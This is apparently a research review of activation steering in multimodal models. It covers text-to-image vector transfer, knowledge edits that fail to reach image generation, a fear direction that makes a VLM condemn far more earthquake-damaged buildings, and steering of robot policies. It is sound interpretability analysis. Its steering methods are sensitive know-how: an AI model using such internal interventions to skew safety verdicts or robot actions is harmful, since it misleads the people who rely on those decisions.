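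To test transfer from images to text, the researchers made a vector for low resolution by reducing pictures to 48 × 48 pixels. When they added it to text, UniAR's descriptions became short and vague. In one example, a 65-word passage shrank to 36 words and included the phrases "blurry view" and "not sure what I'm doing". Other vectors of the same magnitude, including random ones, gave answers of 57 to 73 words, so the shortening depended on the vector's direction.

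A vector for camera height worked on images but hardly on text. After the words "The shot was taken from", the vector raised UniAR's probability of "below" from 3.7% to 12.8%, but a different word remained the most likely at every steering strength. When asked directly whether the shot came from above or below, UniAR always answered "above".

The formality and French vectors probably transferred through associations the model had learned, since formal writing often accompanies formal occasions and French text often accompanies pictures of France. The pairs isolated a linguistic property, which the scene in a picture doesn't have, so text and images must share something else. It could be a broader concept of formality or Frenchness, or just a statistical link from the linguistic property to the visual one. Either would let an experimenter steer images with a vector made from text. A broad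 concept of Frenchness, unlike a statistical link of this kind, would also let a vector made from pictures of French streets change the language in which the model writes, but the experiment did not test this.

### Similar directions in separate regions

In UniAR's middle layers, as in the toy model, pictures and sentences occupy separate regions. The average happy picture is far closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the happy and sad pictures are edits of the same scenes and so have to be close together. The happy-minus-sad vector for pictures and the one for sentences still have a cosine of 0.47, about 30 standard deviations above what random directions would give.

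The table compares the cosines in the three models with recovery in UniAR, all at the middle layers.

| Concept | Cosine in UniAR | Cosine in Emu3.5 | Cosine in Liquid | UniAR, text vectors on images | UniAR, image vectors on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
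| Size | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Depth | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Position | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | native vector too weak |
| Colour | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Cosine and recovery have a moderate rank correlation (ρ = 0.38) over all three models and layer ranges, excluding left and right, but the relationship is loose. For example, the depth vectors in UniAR are almost perpendicular but work nearly equally well. The colour vectors are the most similar of all, but the image vector recovers less than half of the native effect on text.

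The correlation is also less reliable than its p-value of below 0.01 suggests. Its 63 points are not independent, because they come from seven concepts, each measured three times in each model. Recovery also depends on the native vector, which has nothing to do with transfer. When the transferred vector's own score replaces recovery, the correlation for image vectors applied to text falls from 0.47 to 0.04 in Emu3.5 and from 0.69 to 0.35 in Liquid. It persists only for text vectors applied to images in UniAR, where it rises from 0.76 to 0.80.

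Emu3.5's cosines are close to zero for every concept except colour, where they reach at most 0.24. Some of this is noise. Vectors computed separately from two halves of the pairs agreed well for most concepts, but less well for the emotion and left-right image vectors of Emu3.5 and Liquid. But noise is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.47 to 0.09, and it can't explain the low cosines of the stable vectors.

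Text vectors nevertheless steer images in Emu3.5. The emotion vector from text has a cosine of 0.09 with the one from images, so even at its greatest strength of 5, it moves the activation by only 0.45 along the image vector. The image vector itself was applied at strengths up to 1.5. The text vector still has a recovery of 1.18, so most of its effect must come from parts orthogonal to the image vector, as with the story and face vectors in VLMs.

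The text vector may work like an extra word in the prompt. It comes from the activation at the word "happy" or "sad", and these models learned to draw what a text describes. If some of that word's representation appears at the image tokens, later layers might process it as part of the description. This would be real transfer, but it would not require a common direction for happiness in words and in faces. Averaging the text and image vectors also gave no sign of a common direction. If both were noisy measurements of the same direction, their average should steer better than either one. In text generation, the best average had an AUC of 0.58 and the text vector alone had 0.56, a difference too small for the judge to detect reliably.

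### Transfer from text to images only

According to Zeng and colleagues, the most similar earlier study is *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* by Wang and Li (2026). It reports that text-derived vectors steer image generation well, but that image-derived vectors steer text poorly.

Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating language and images and so is not strictly a unified model. It also generates images by diffusion, starting from noise and gradually removing it. The model card for ByteDance Seed's *BAGEL 7B MoT* lists components with different origins, including the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a visual encoder and an image autoencoder from another project. A direction that has a meaning in BAGEL's image weights might have none in its language weights.

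Separate weights can't fully explain the limited transfer, since Wang and Li also found it in models that generate text and images token by token. *Architecture Decoupling Is Not All You Need For Unified Multimodal Model* (2025) examined how strongly text and image tokens attend to each other in models whose parts are separated to different degrees. It concludes that separation does not remove the conflict between understanding and generating images, so whether an architecture is shared or divided may not determine how a model works internally.

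The methods differed too. Wang and Li derived their image vectors from minimally different text inputs, whereas Zeng and colleagues used edited pictures. Wang and Li also tested text with closed questions, which can miss a vector's effect. The camera vector, for example, changed the probabilities of UniAR's words but never its answer to a closed question. In a free description, the same change could affect any of dozens of words. Deriving BAGEL's vectors from edited pictures and testing them with free descriptions would show how much of the disagreement is due to the model.

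The two studies' results also differ less than their conclusions. Both studies found that text vectors steer images. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, Zeng and colleagues too found that transfer from images to text was weak, except at the late layers. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from their results on UniAR. They report in an appendix that they tried several other models first, including BAGEL, and moved to UniAR partly because their quick tests of transfer worked there, even for concepts that had failed before. UniAR shows that transfer in both directions is possible, but it may be better at this than most such models.

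Experiments on training point to a similar asymmetry. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) taught models a new object under an invented name, either only by captioning pictures of it or only by drawing it. Models that learned to caption the object could also draw it, but models that learned to draw it could only pick its name from a list, not produce it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that training on language and image understanding improves image generation, while training on image generation does little to improve the other two, and that the size of the benefit depends on the concept.

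*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) partly conflicts with this. In its three case studies, understanding and generation each improved the other when both drew on the same knowledge. All three papers measure what a model learns, not which directions it uses, but they make it less likely that noisy image vectors alone explain the asymmetry in steering.

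The layers where steering works best are less consistent. *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that text and images pull shared weights in conflicting directions during training, especially in the shallow and deep layers, and less in the middle layers, where representations are more abstract. This would fit with text vectors generally steering images best at the middle layers. But image vectors steered text best at the early layers in UniAR and at the late layers in Emu3.5 and Liquid, which this explanation would not predict.

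### Facts that change in text but not in pictures

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge editing instead of steering in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*. Knowledge editing alters a few of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, for example that apples are blue. The researchers edited the models with text alone, then asked for a picture of the subject using prompts that mentioned neither the old answer nor the new one. Their benchmark covers 2,971 subjects, with edits to attributes such as colour and material and to relations such as location.

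One study tested several editing methods on Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. The edits changed up to about 92% of the written answers, but the new fact appeared in at most 18.5% of the pictures. One method, PMET, changed 72.2% of the written answers in Ovis-U1 but only 9.7% of the pictures.

The test for pictures was harder than the test for text. A written answer counted as correct if its first token was right, while a picture counted only if another VLM judged that it showed the new fact. Some prompts, such as those for scenes with several interacting objects or for things made from the edited object, were also much more demanding than the question the edit had targeted. These differences exaggerate the gap, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

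Gao and colleagues trace the failure to the path between the language model and the image generator. In models that connect the two through a projection, the projection can weaken the change before it reaches the generator. In models without a projection, the change reaches the generator but is often too weak to override what the generator has learned, such as the usual colour of apples. Prompting the edited model to write out facts about the subject before drawing it raised accuracy for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 percentage points. The generator could therefore use the new fact once the model had written it out.

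The failed edits are compatible with the steering results. An edited model has to retrieve "blue" when the prompt mentions an apple and then pass it to the part that generates the image. A colour vector added to the image tokens skips both steps, and the experimenter can increase its strength until the picture changes. Image generation therefore responds to a direction from text, even though information stored for text does not always reach it on its own. The failed edits are probably the better guide to how a model behaves when no one is adding vectors.

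### Separate tokens and a single point of exchange

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) provides the remaining evidence of separation, which comes from the tokens themselves. It compares native multimodal models, trained from scratch to generate text and images, with models that were adapted from language models or that produce only text. In the native models, text and image tokens were nearly perpendicular throughout the layers. When these models answered questions about a picture, visual information tended to reach the text through a single token just after the picture, which the paper calls a narrow gate. In the other models, it passed through many image tokens.

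Tokens in separate regions can still have similar concept vectors, as in the toy model. The finding also fits some of the steered models better than others. The average cosine similarity between a random text activation and a random image activation is 0.17 in Emu3.5, 0.42 in Liquid and 0.65 in UniAR.

Serra and colleagues attribute the gate partly to training from scratch and partly to image tokens that encode low-level detail. The second factor might also explain why UniAR differs from the other steered models. Its image tokens come from an encoder already aligned with language, and its text and image concept vectors are the most similar of the three models. Emu3.5 and Liquid predict tokens that describe pixels, and the cosines between their text and image vectors are mostly low. If this explanation is right, some of the agreement between text and images in UniAR comes from its visual encoder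 rather than from the shared weights. The three models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish this. A better test would train the same model twice, once with each kind of image token, and compare how well the vectors transfer.

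## A fear direction and a model that judges earthquake damage

When Xing and colleagues added a fear direction to a VLM, its answers moved towards "dangerous", but those answers only described the face it was already judging. A stricter test would take the direction from one kind of picture and apply it to a practical decision about something unrelated. Zhou (2026) ran such a test in *FearCaut-Qwen*, using buildings damaged by earthquakes. A fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes made a VLM declare far more buildings unsafe. Nearly all of the effect arose while the model was describing the damage, before it gave a verdict.

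### From photographs to a verdict

The model was Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which Zhou used without further training in a reconstruction of SeisMLLM, a published system for assessing buildings after earthquakes. In the perception stage, the model receives all the photographs of a building and writes a report that gives the type of construction and grades six hazards, such as collapse, leaning, and falling chimneys, as "not visible", "minor or none", "moderate", or "severe". In the reasoning stage, software uses the report to look up three similar buildings and the relevant inspection rules. The model reads all of this and chooses one of three verdicts: green (inspected), yellow (restricted use), or red (unsafe). Zhou took the verdict with the highest probability, so a steered model's unusual phrasing could not count as a change of verdict.

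Zhou computed the fear direction from FindingEmo, a set of photographs of whole scenes that people had labelled by emotion. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 211 fearful and 211 neutral scenes, measured at the last token of the prompt in layers 22 to 24 of 28. A direction computed from disaster scenes might partly represent rubble, so Zhou first removed pictures of damaged buildings with a keyword list and a CLIP filter. These filters and a check for duplicates excluded 45% of the fearful photographs but only 7% of the happy ones.

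Zhou fixed the direction and its strength before testing them on buildings. The strength was half the difference between fearful and neutral scenes, or about 7% of the length of a typical activation. Xing and colleagues had added much longer emotion vectors, at half the length of an activation.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The test set contained 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others, of which 17 were green and 11 yellow. Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 as unsafe and none of the 28. It may have failed to recognise the damage in the other 27, or recognised it but required more evidence before classifying a building as unsafe.

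Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these explanations. Suppose that the photographs of each building give the model some amount of evidence that the building is unsafe, and that the model says "unsafe" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies between buildings along a bell curve, and the curve for unsafe buildings is centred higher than the curve for the others. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them, and it is positive when the model requires more evidence than the midpoint. If $H$ is the share of unsafe buildings that the model flags (the hit rate) and $F$ is the share of other buildings that it flags (the false-alarm rate), then

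$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for 84%, −1 for 16% and −2 for 2.3%. A model that flags 84% of unsafe buildings and 16% of the others has $d' = 2$ and $c = 0$. A model that flags 50% of unsafe buildings and 2.3% of the others also has $d' = 2$, but its criterion is 1. The two models separate the groups equally well, but the second misses more unsafe buildings because it requires more evidence to flag one. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a $d'$ of 1 with an accuracy of 69% and a $d'$ of 2 with 84%, where guessing gives 50%.

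For a proportion of zero, $z$ is infinite, and the unsteered model had no false alarms. Zhou therefore used a standard correction, which adds half a case to the flagged buildings and one case to the total:

$$H = \frac{10 + 0.5}{37 + 1} = 0.276, \qquad F = \frac{0 + 0.5}{28 + 1} = 0.017.$$

These rates give $z(H) = -0.5938$ and $z(F) = -2.1144$. The sensitivity is $z(H) - z(F) = 1.521$, and the criterion is $-\frac{1}{2}(z(H) + z(F)) = 1.354$. Zhou concludes that the model distinguishes the buildings reasonably well but is biased against calling any of them unsafe.

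### What the fear direction changed

With the fear direction added in both stages, the model flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings (75.7%), up from 27.0%. It gave 38 red verdicts in total, so the other 10 were false alarms, or 36% of the 28 remaining buildings. With the same correction, the formulas give a sensitivity of 1.03 and a criterion of −0.16 for these counts. These values agree with the changes Zhou reports, −0.493 in sensitivity and −1.515 in the criterion.

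The table gives the results for the main conditions. Counts that Zhou does not report are calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added in both stages | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear added in the perception stage | 27 | 9 | 1.04 | −0.07 |
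| Fear added in the reasoning stage | 11 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| Fear subtracted in both stages | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector of the same length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| No steering, accurate reports supplied | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |

The change in the criterion is large even compared with changes measured in people. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, researchers told people either to catch every target or to avoid false alarms, and the criterion differed between the two instructions by 0.23 to 1.54, depending on the person.

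The loss of sensitivity is much less certain, because Zhou's unsteered model had no false alarms. If it had wrongly flagged just one building, its sensitivity would have been 1.03, the same as with steering, but the criterion would still have moved by about 1.27. In comparisons without such extreme rates, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing language models' response bias altered $d'$ by only 0.10 on average.

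Another of Zhou's comparisons makes the loss look even less reliable. Zhou lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities until it gave 38 red verdicts. The model then flagged 25 unsafe buildings and 13 others, for a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.53. If both bell curves had the same width, as the formulas assume, moving the threshold would have left sensitivity near 1.52, apart from sampling error. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in all three language models he tested, and with unequal widths $d'$ depends on where the threshold is set.

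When compared at 38 red verdicts each, the steered model did better than the unsteered one by three buildings. Zhou presents this as a practical argument for steering, but the difference is too small to establish whether the fear direction makes the model better or worse at distinguishing buildings. The experiment does show that steering made the model much more likely to call buildings unsafe. The higher recall is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the test buildings are unsafe. The unsteered model chose the correct verdict out of three 40% of the time, while answering "red" every time would have scored 57%.

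Similar evidence comes from text-only models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered language models deciding whether to call a software tool. In one Mistral model, steering raised the share of cases in which it called the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion from 0.39 to −0.13. They chose steering strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value, so the experiment was designed to find shifts in the criterion. Of sixteen models, eleven moved significantly towards calling the tool, but only four passed both controls, one of which compared the effect with that of random vectors.

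### How specific the effect is to fear

Subtracting the fear direction eliminated red verdicts, so the direction affects verdicts both when added and when subtracted. The sensitivity of −0.11 in this condition comes entirely from the correction and the unequal sizes of the two groups. Because the model flagged no buildings, the number gives no information about how well it distinguishes them.

A single random vector of the same length added two hits and two false alarms. Zhou also tried five other random vectors at twice the strength. The most effective added four hits, while the fear direction added 23 at that strength. A happiness direction, made the same way as the fear direction, added only one hit at the normal strength. These results make it unlikely that the fear direction adds hits merely by disturbing the activations or by adding emotion of any kind.

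The direction might still represent something broader than fear, such as unpleasantness or a sense that something is wrong. A sadness direction would have helped to test this, but at every positive strength Zhou tried, it made the model label almost every emotional photograph "sad". The size of the fear direction's effect on such photographs is also unclear. It raised the share labelled as fearful by 46 percentage points on 280 held-out photographs, but at the same strength only from 5% to 13% on the 280 photographs used to choose that strength. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

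Zhou also selected 256 individual neurons involved in recognising fear. Switching them off reduced the model's recognition of fearful photographs by 12.9 percentage points and hardly affected the other emotions. For buildings, either switching them off or amplifying them changed the number of hits by only one, so these neurons don't account for the transfer to buildings. This is some reason to doubt that the direction works through the model's ordinary recognition of fear, but not a strong one, since switching off the neurons had a modest effect even on emotional photographs and the direction may be a much stronger intervention.

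Fear plausibly influences decisions. Psychologists have often found that it makes people avoid risks, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering language models towards fear makes them more averse to gambles. But estimating how badly a wall has cracked is different from preferring safe bets, and the effect of steering on the model's judgments of buildings depends on the descriptions of damage.

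### Steering the report and steering the verdict

Zhou could test the two stages separately, which is rarely possible inside a single network. Adding the fear direction only during the perception stage, when the model writes its report, produced 17 more hits. Steering both stages had produced 18 more, so the perception stage alone recovered 94.4% of the effect. Zhou then steered only the reasoning stage, keeping the original report, the similar buildings and the rules unchanged, and this added one hit.

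These results fit a chain in which steering changes the description, and the description then changes the verdict. If the direction affected the description and the verdict separately, steering the reasoning stage should have changed more verdicts even with the report held constant. It is also unlikely that the direction just favours the word "unsafe", because that would have affected the reasoning stage too.

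However, the chain is partly a product of the design, because the reasoning stage works from the written report and the photographs can affect the verdict only through that text. A robot policy doesn't have to turn what it processes into text, so a direction in it could influence movement without first changing a description. The experiment also covers only one model and one task, in which the verdict is a choice between three phrases, so it doesn't show whether the direction would change a physical action.

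Another possible reason that steering the reasoning stage did so little is that the fear direction came from pictures, while that stage handles text. Zeng and colleagues found that vectors from pictures often steer text poorly. A direction from frightening stories, like those Xing and colleagues used, might have a larger effect. Without that test, the weak result could be due to poor transfer between modalities or to fear having no influence on the reasoning stage.

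The last row of the table also complicates Zhou's claim that the baseline's problem is reluctance and not perception. When Zhou replaced the model's reports with the accurate ones published with the dataset, hits rose from 10 to 23 with no false alarms. Much of the apparent reluctance therefore came from poor reports. With accurate reports, the model still missed 14 unsafe buildings, so the reasoning stage probably adds some reluctance.

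### More damage or less caution

In the perception stage, the model has to see the damage, grade it and put it into words. Adding the fear direction might make it report more damage, such as a leaning wall it didn't report before. It might also make the model describe the same damage in stronger terms, such as "severe" instead of "moderate". Either change would produce more red verdicts.

The shift in the criterion doesn't show which of these readings is correct. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, show why with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards. They simulated an observer who sees lines of 5 and 7 centimetres and says "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6 centimetres. Outward tails make both lines look longer, so the observer says "long" more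 often for both. The criterion measure falls and $d'$ stays the same, as they would if the observer saw the lines correctly but used a lower threshold. In the same way, $d'$ and $c$ would be the same whether all the photographs looked worse to the model or they looked the same and the model needed less evidence for a red verdict.

According to *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, telling such cases apart requires a direct measure of the internal state. The written reports are the closest thing to such a measure in Zhou's experiment, and they give mixed evidence.

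The total amount of damage the model reported explains little of the fear direction's effect on its verdicts. Zhou converted the six hazard grades into numbers and added them up for each building. Adding the fear direction raised the average total from 5.02 to 6.57, with higher totals for 21 buildings and lower ones for 15. But subtracting the direction also raised the average, from 5.31 to 6.60, even though it made the verdicts less severe. Across 47 buildings, the change in the total had a correlation of only 0.31 with the change in the verdict.

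The total is a crude measure, though, because some hazards matter more than others. Under the simple inspection rule that Zhou used for reference, severe leaning is enough for a red verdict, but a severe chimney hazard and severe ground movement together give only yellow. If "severe" counts as three points, the red building totals 3 and the yellow building totals 6. Adding the direction and subtracting it could both raise the total but affect different hazards. Separate figures for collapse, leaning and structural distortion would test this better.

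Zhou did not measure how cautiously the reports were worded, so the evidence for the other reading is indirect. The fear direction acts in layers 22 to 24. Rajaram et al. and Kachko et al. found that changing image tokens that late has little effect in other VLMs. If the same is true of Qwen2.5-VL, the direction probably acts mainly on the words of the report as the model writes them. That would fit a change in grading or phrasing better than a change in what the model extracts from the pictures.

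A change of tone can't fully explain the effect either. With steering, agreement on the type of construction fell to 27 of the 65 buildings, and writing less cautiously wouldn't lead a model to describe a wooden house as brick. Steering may also affect the verdict through the precedents the software finds. The software uses the construction type and the rest of the report to search for similar buildings, so an altered report can lead to different precedents, which may change the verdict even if the description of the damage is no worse. Steering only the perception stage doesn't rule this out, because the software still searches with the altered report.

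Changing the question could help separate the readings. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, gave people the same perceptual task under two sets of instructions, each linking what they perceived to the answers in a different way. Dong and colleagues asked language models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, and found that some models' reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no". Zhou's model could similarly grade how intact each part of a building is. Those grades should fall if the fear direction makes the model see more damage, but stay the same or even rise if it only makes the model more likely to write "severe" or other strong words.

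## Steering robots with directions taken from words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered robot policies with directions taken from words. When they strengthened the parts of a policy associated with "slow" and "safe", it commanded slower movements. Later tests of the method had mixed results, and directions learned from a robot's own behaviour have worked more reliably.

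### Choosing vectors by the words they decode to

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the input at one token, the $w_i$ are vectors that stay the same for every input, and $f_i(x)$ is the weight on $w_i$. Häon and colleagues call the $w_i$ value vectors. OpenVLA has about 352,000 of them.

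A value vector has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so the model's last layer can convert it into scores for words. The researchers looked for vectors whose highest-scoring words included, for example, "slow", "slowly" and "slowest". While the robot was running, they set the weights of a selected group $S$ to a fixed number $\alpha$ and left all other weights alone:

$$\mathrm{FFN}'(x) = \mathrm{FFN}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - f_i(x))\, w_i$$

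The second term is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If a "slow" vector has a weight of 0.5 and the experimenter sets that weight to 10, the layer's output moves by 9.5 times the vector. If the weight is already 10, the output stays the same. The method needs no recordings of slow and fast robots, which helps because robot data is expensive.

This approach requires value vectors to keep their meanings when a VLM becomes a VLA. To check this, Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors per layer from $\pi_0$ and from PaliGemma, the VLM that $\pi_0$ is built on. They looked for vectors where at least four of the top 30 entries shared a pattern, and found them at similar rates in both models. For example, one of $\pi_0$'s vectors decoded to "tough", "strength" and "strong". Entries that stand for robot actions also appeared among the top entries in every layer, most often in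 the last.

### Slow and low, but not fast and high

The researchers steered OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks. They strengthened 10 or 20 vectors for "fast" or "slow" and ran each task ten times per setting. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.7% farther with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. The difference ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the hand moved no farther with "fast" than with "slow". This comparison doesn't show whether the "fast" vectors sped the robot up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

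The experiments on a real arm suggest that "slow" produced most of the effect. Häon and colleagues used $\pi_0$-FAST, a version of $\pi_0$ that outputs actions as tokens, as OpenVLA does. They fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate. The height varied in the first set and the speed in the second, but the instructions mentioned neither. For each concept, they then strengthened six value vectors and recorded ten runs.

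The "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect, as did six random vectors. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than steering. The arm carried out the steered commands in the height test, but in the speed test it carried out only the unsteered ones, while the computer recorded what the steered policies would have commanded in the same situations. The speed test therefore compares the policies fairly at each step, but it doesn't show how a steered arm would behave over a whole task.

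These results seemed to show that word meanings carry over into motion. The researchers had chosen the vectors only by the words associated with them, the policy had learned to output only actions, and no instruction in the fine-tuning data had linked slow movements with the word "slow". The link might therefore have come from the original training on text and images.

It could also have come from earlier robot training. The instructions in $\pi_0$'s original training data, which Häon and colleagues did not have, may have included words like "slowly". Some of the selected vectors also promote particular commands. One "slow" vector in $\pi_0$-FAST has four action tokens among its top ten entries, and the second entry of an "up" vector in OpenVLA is a command. Strengthening such a vector could move the arm directly, whatever the word means to the model. A direct effect on the commands would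 fit the results in OpenVLA, where "up" vectors from the second half of the network moved the hand nearly as far as those from all layers, while those from the first half had very little effect.

### The failed test with coloured chips

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tried the method on a different choice, between red and yellow chips on a table. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to move a robot arm towards either colour. For the steering test, they gave it the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and strengthened six value vectors for one of the colours. The "red" vectors decoded to words such as "crimson" and "scarlet", and the "yellow" ones to words such as "gold" and "amber". They ran each condition ten times, balancing the chips' positions, and compared how close the arm came to each colour.

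The vectors did not consistently move the arm towards their colour, and the results overlapped with those for six random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect, so the policy could tell the colours apart and reach for either one. The failure was therefore in the steering. Ten runs may be too few to detect a modest effect, but Häon and colleagues detected theirs with the same number.

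The choice of model may explain part of the difference. In $\pi_0$-FAST, the language model itself produces the action tokens. $\pi_{0.5}$ uses a separate action expert and discards the VLM's final output, so the policy never produces the words that a value vector decodes to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns more generally that tools made for language models can still give plausible numbers for a VLA when those numbers no longer mean the same thing.

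Small changes to $\pi_{0.5}$'s VLM also tend to have little effect. When Jin and colleagues switched off single SAE features in simulation, average success fell from about 97% to no lower than 94% for any layer and selection method. But switching off just one of the features chosen for their activity in the action expert usually reduced success to almost zero. Changes to the VLM do matter when they are large and early enough. Switching off 16 random features at once in its first layer reduced success to 8% on one group of tasks, but doing the same in layer 16 had little effect.

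The other difference is the concept being steered. Slowness can apply to every movement in any scene, while colour has to guide the arm to a particular place. The value-vector method sets the same weights at every token, so it strengthens "red" on the yellow chips as much as on the red ones. The reference mark that Song and colleagues found in VLMs can direct a model to an object because it affects only that object's tokens. Steering could therefore fail with colour and succeed with speed, even in the same model.

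### Directions learned from the robot's own behaviour

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also tested value vectors on $\pi_{0.5}$, to compare them with a method of their own. Their method starts with a linear probe, which averages the activations $x$ over all tokens in a layer and predicts some feature of the robot's behaviour:

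$$\hat{\xi} = W \cdot x + b$$

If the prediction is outside the desired range, they add the shortest vector that moves it to the nearest limit $\xi^*$:

$$u = (\xi^* - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

Suppose $W = (3, 4)$ and the probe predicts that the robot will lift a bowl by 15 cm, while the limit is 10 cm. The vector is then $-5 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, which lowers the prediction by 5 cm. If the prediction is within the range, the method adds nothing.

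Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear probes to predict the position of the robot's hand from the activations of four VLAs, with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction. High accuracy is less impressive for models that receive the robot's joint positions as input, but OpenVLA receives only a picture and an instruction. In every model, the probes predicted upcoming actions less accurately than the current state.

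For the steering tests, the researchers fitted probes on runs of the unsteered policy, so the directions came from behaviour, not words. The table gives the percentage of runs with the desired behaviour. The bottle test used 100 simulated runs, and each of the other tests used 50 runs on a real robot.

| Desired behaviour | No steering | Prompting | Value vectors | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
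| Grasp a bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Value vectors could therefore influence $\pi_{0.5}$, including which object it chose, so the separate action expert alone is less likely to explain the failure with the chips. The vectors also kept a bowl's lift below 10 cm in about 74% of runs but never raised it above 20 cm. Häon and colleagues had found the same imbalance between "low" and "high".

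It is less clear whether these effects depended on the meanings of the words. With the bottle, the value vectors had a large effect in the wrong direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test random vectors, and almost any strong intervention might bias a policy that chooses each bowl about half the time. Movements can also change easily. When Jin and colleagues amplified one randomly chosen SAE feature in $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert by 50%, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and still succeeded in all 30 attempts.

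Probe-based steering worked in all four tests, but its directions are also hard to interpret. A probe that separates runs where the robot picks up the banana from runs where it picks up the fork might detect the concept of a banana, a decision already made, or an early movement towards one side of the table, and any of these could give a useful steering direction. The researchers recorded only which object the robot picked up, not whether it completed the task with the blender or the oven.

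### When the instruction matters

A direction taken from words may have little effect if the policy mostly ignores language. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied this in five VLAs and in ACT, a policy that takes no language input. The table gives the percentage success rates of four VLAs with the correct instruction and with an empty one. In LIBERO-Object, the scene usually makes the task clear, while in LIBERO-Goal it fits several tasks.

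| Model | Object, correct instruction | Object, empty instruction | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

Losing the instruction reduces success far more when the scene is ambiguous. The fifth VLA, SmolVLA, is an exception on LIBERO-Object, where its success fell from 89.2% to zero. On easy tasks from another benchmark, its success fell only from 85% to 82%. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered three models, Grant and colleagues wrote that vision "completely dominates" language. The larger set of results supports a weaker conclusion, that language's influence depends on the task and the model.

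VLAs can encode information about an instruction even when it has little influence on what they do. Linear probes identified the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy in every VLA, but when the researchers told $\pi_{0.5}$ not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Similarly, the VLMs that called a blue banana yellow had encoded its colour but did not use it for the answer.

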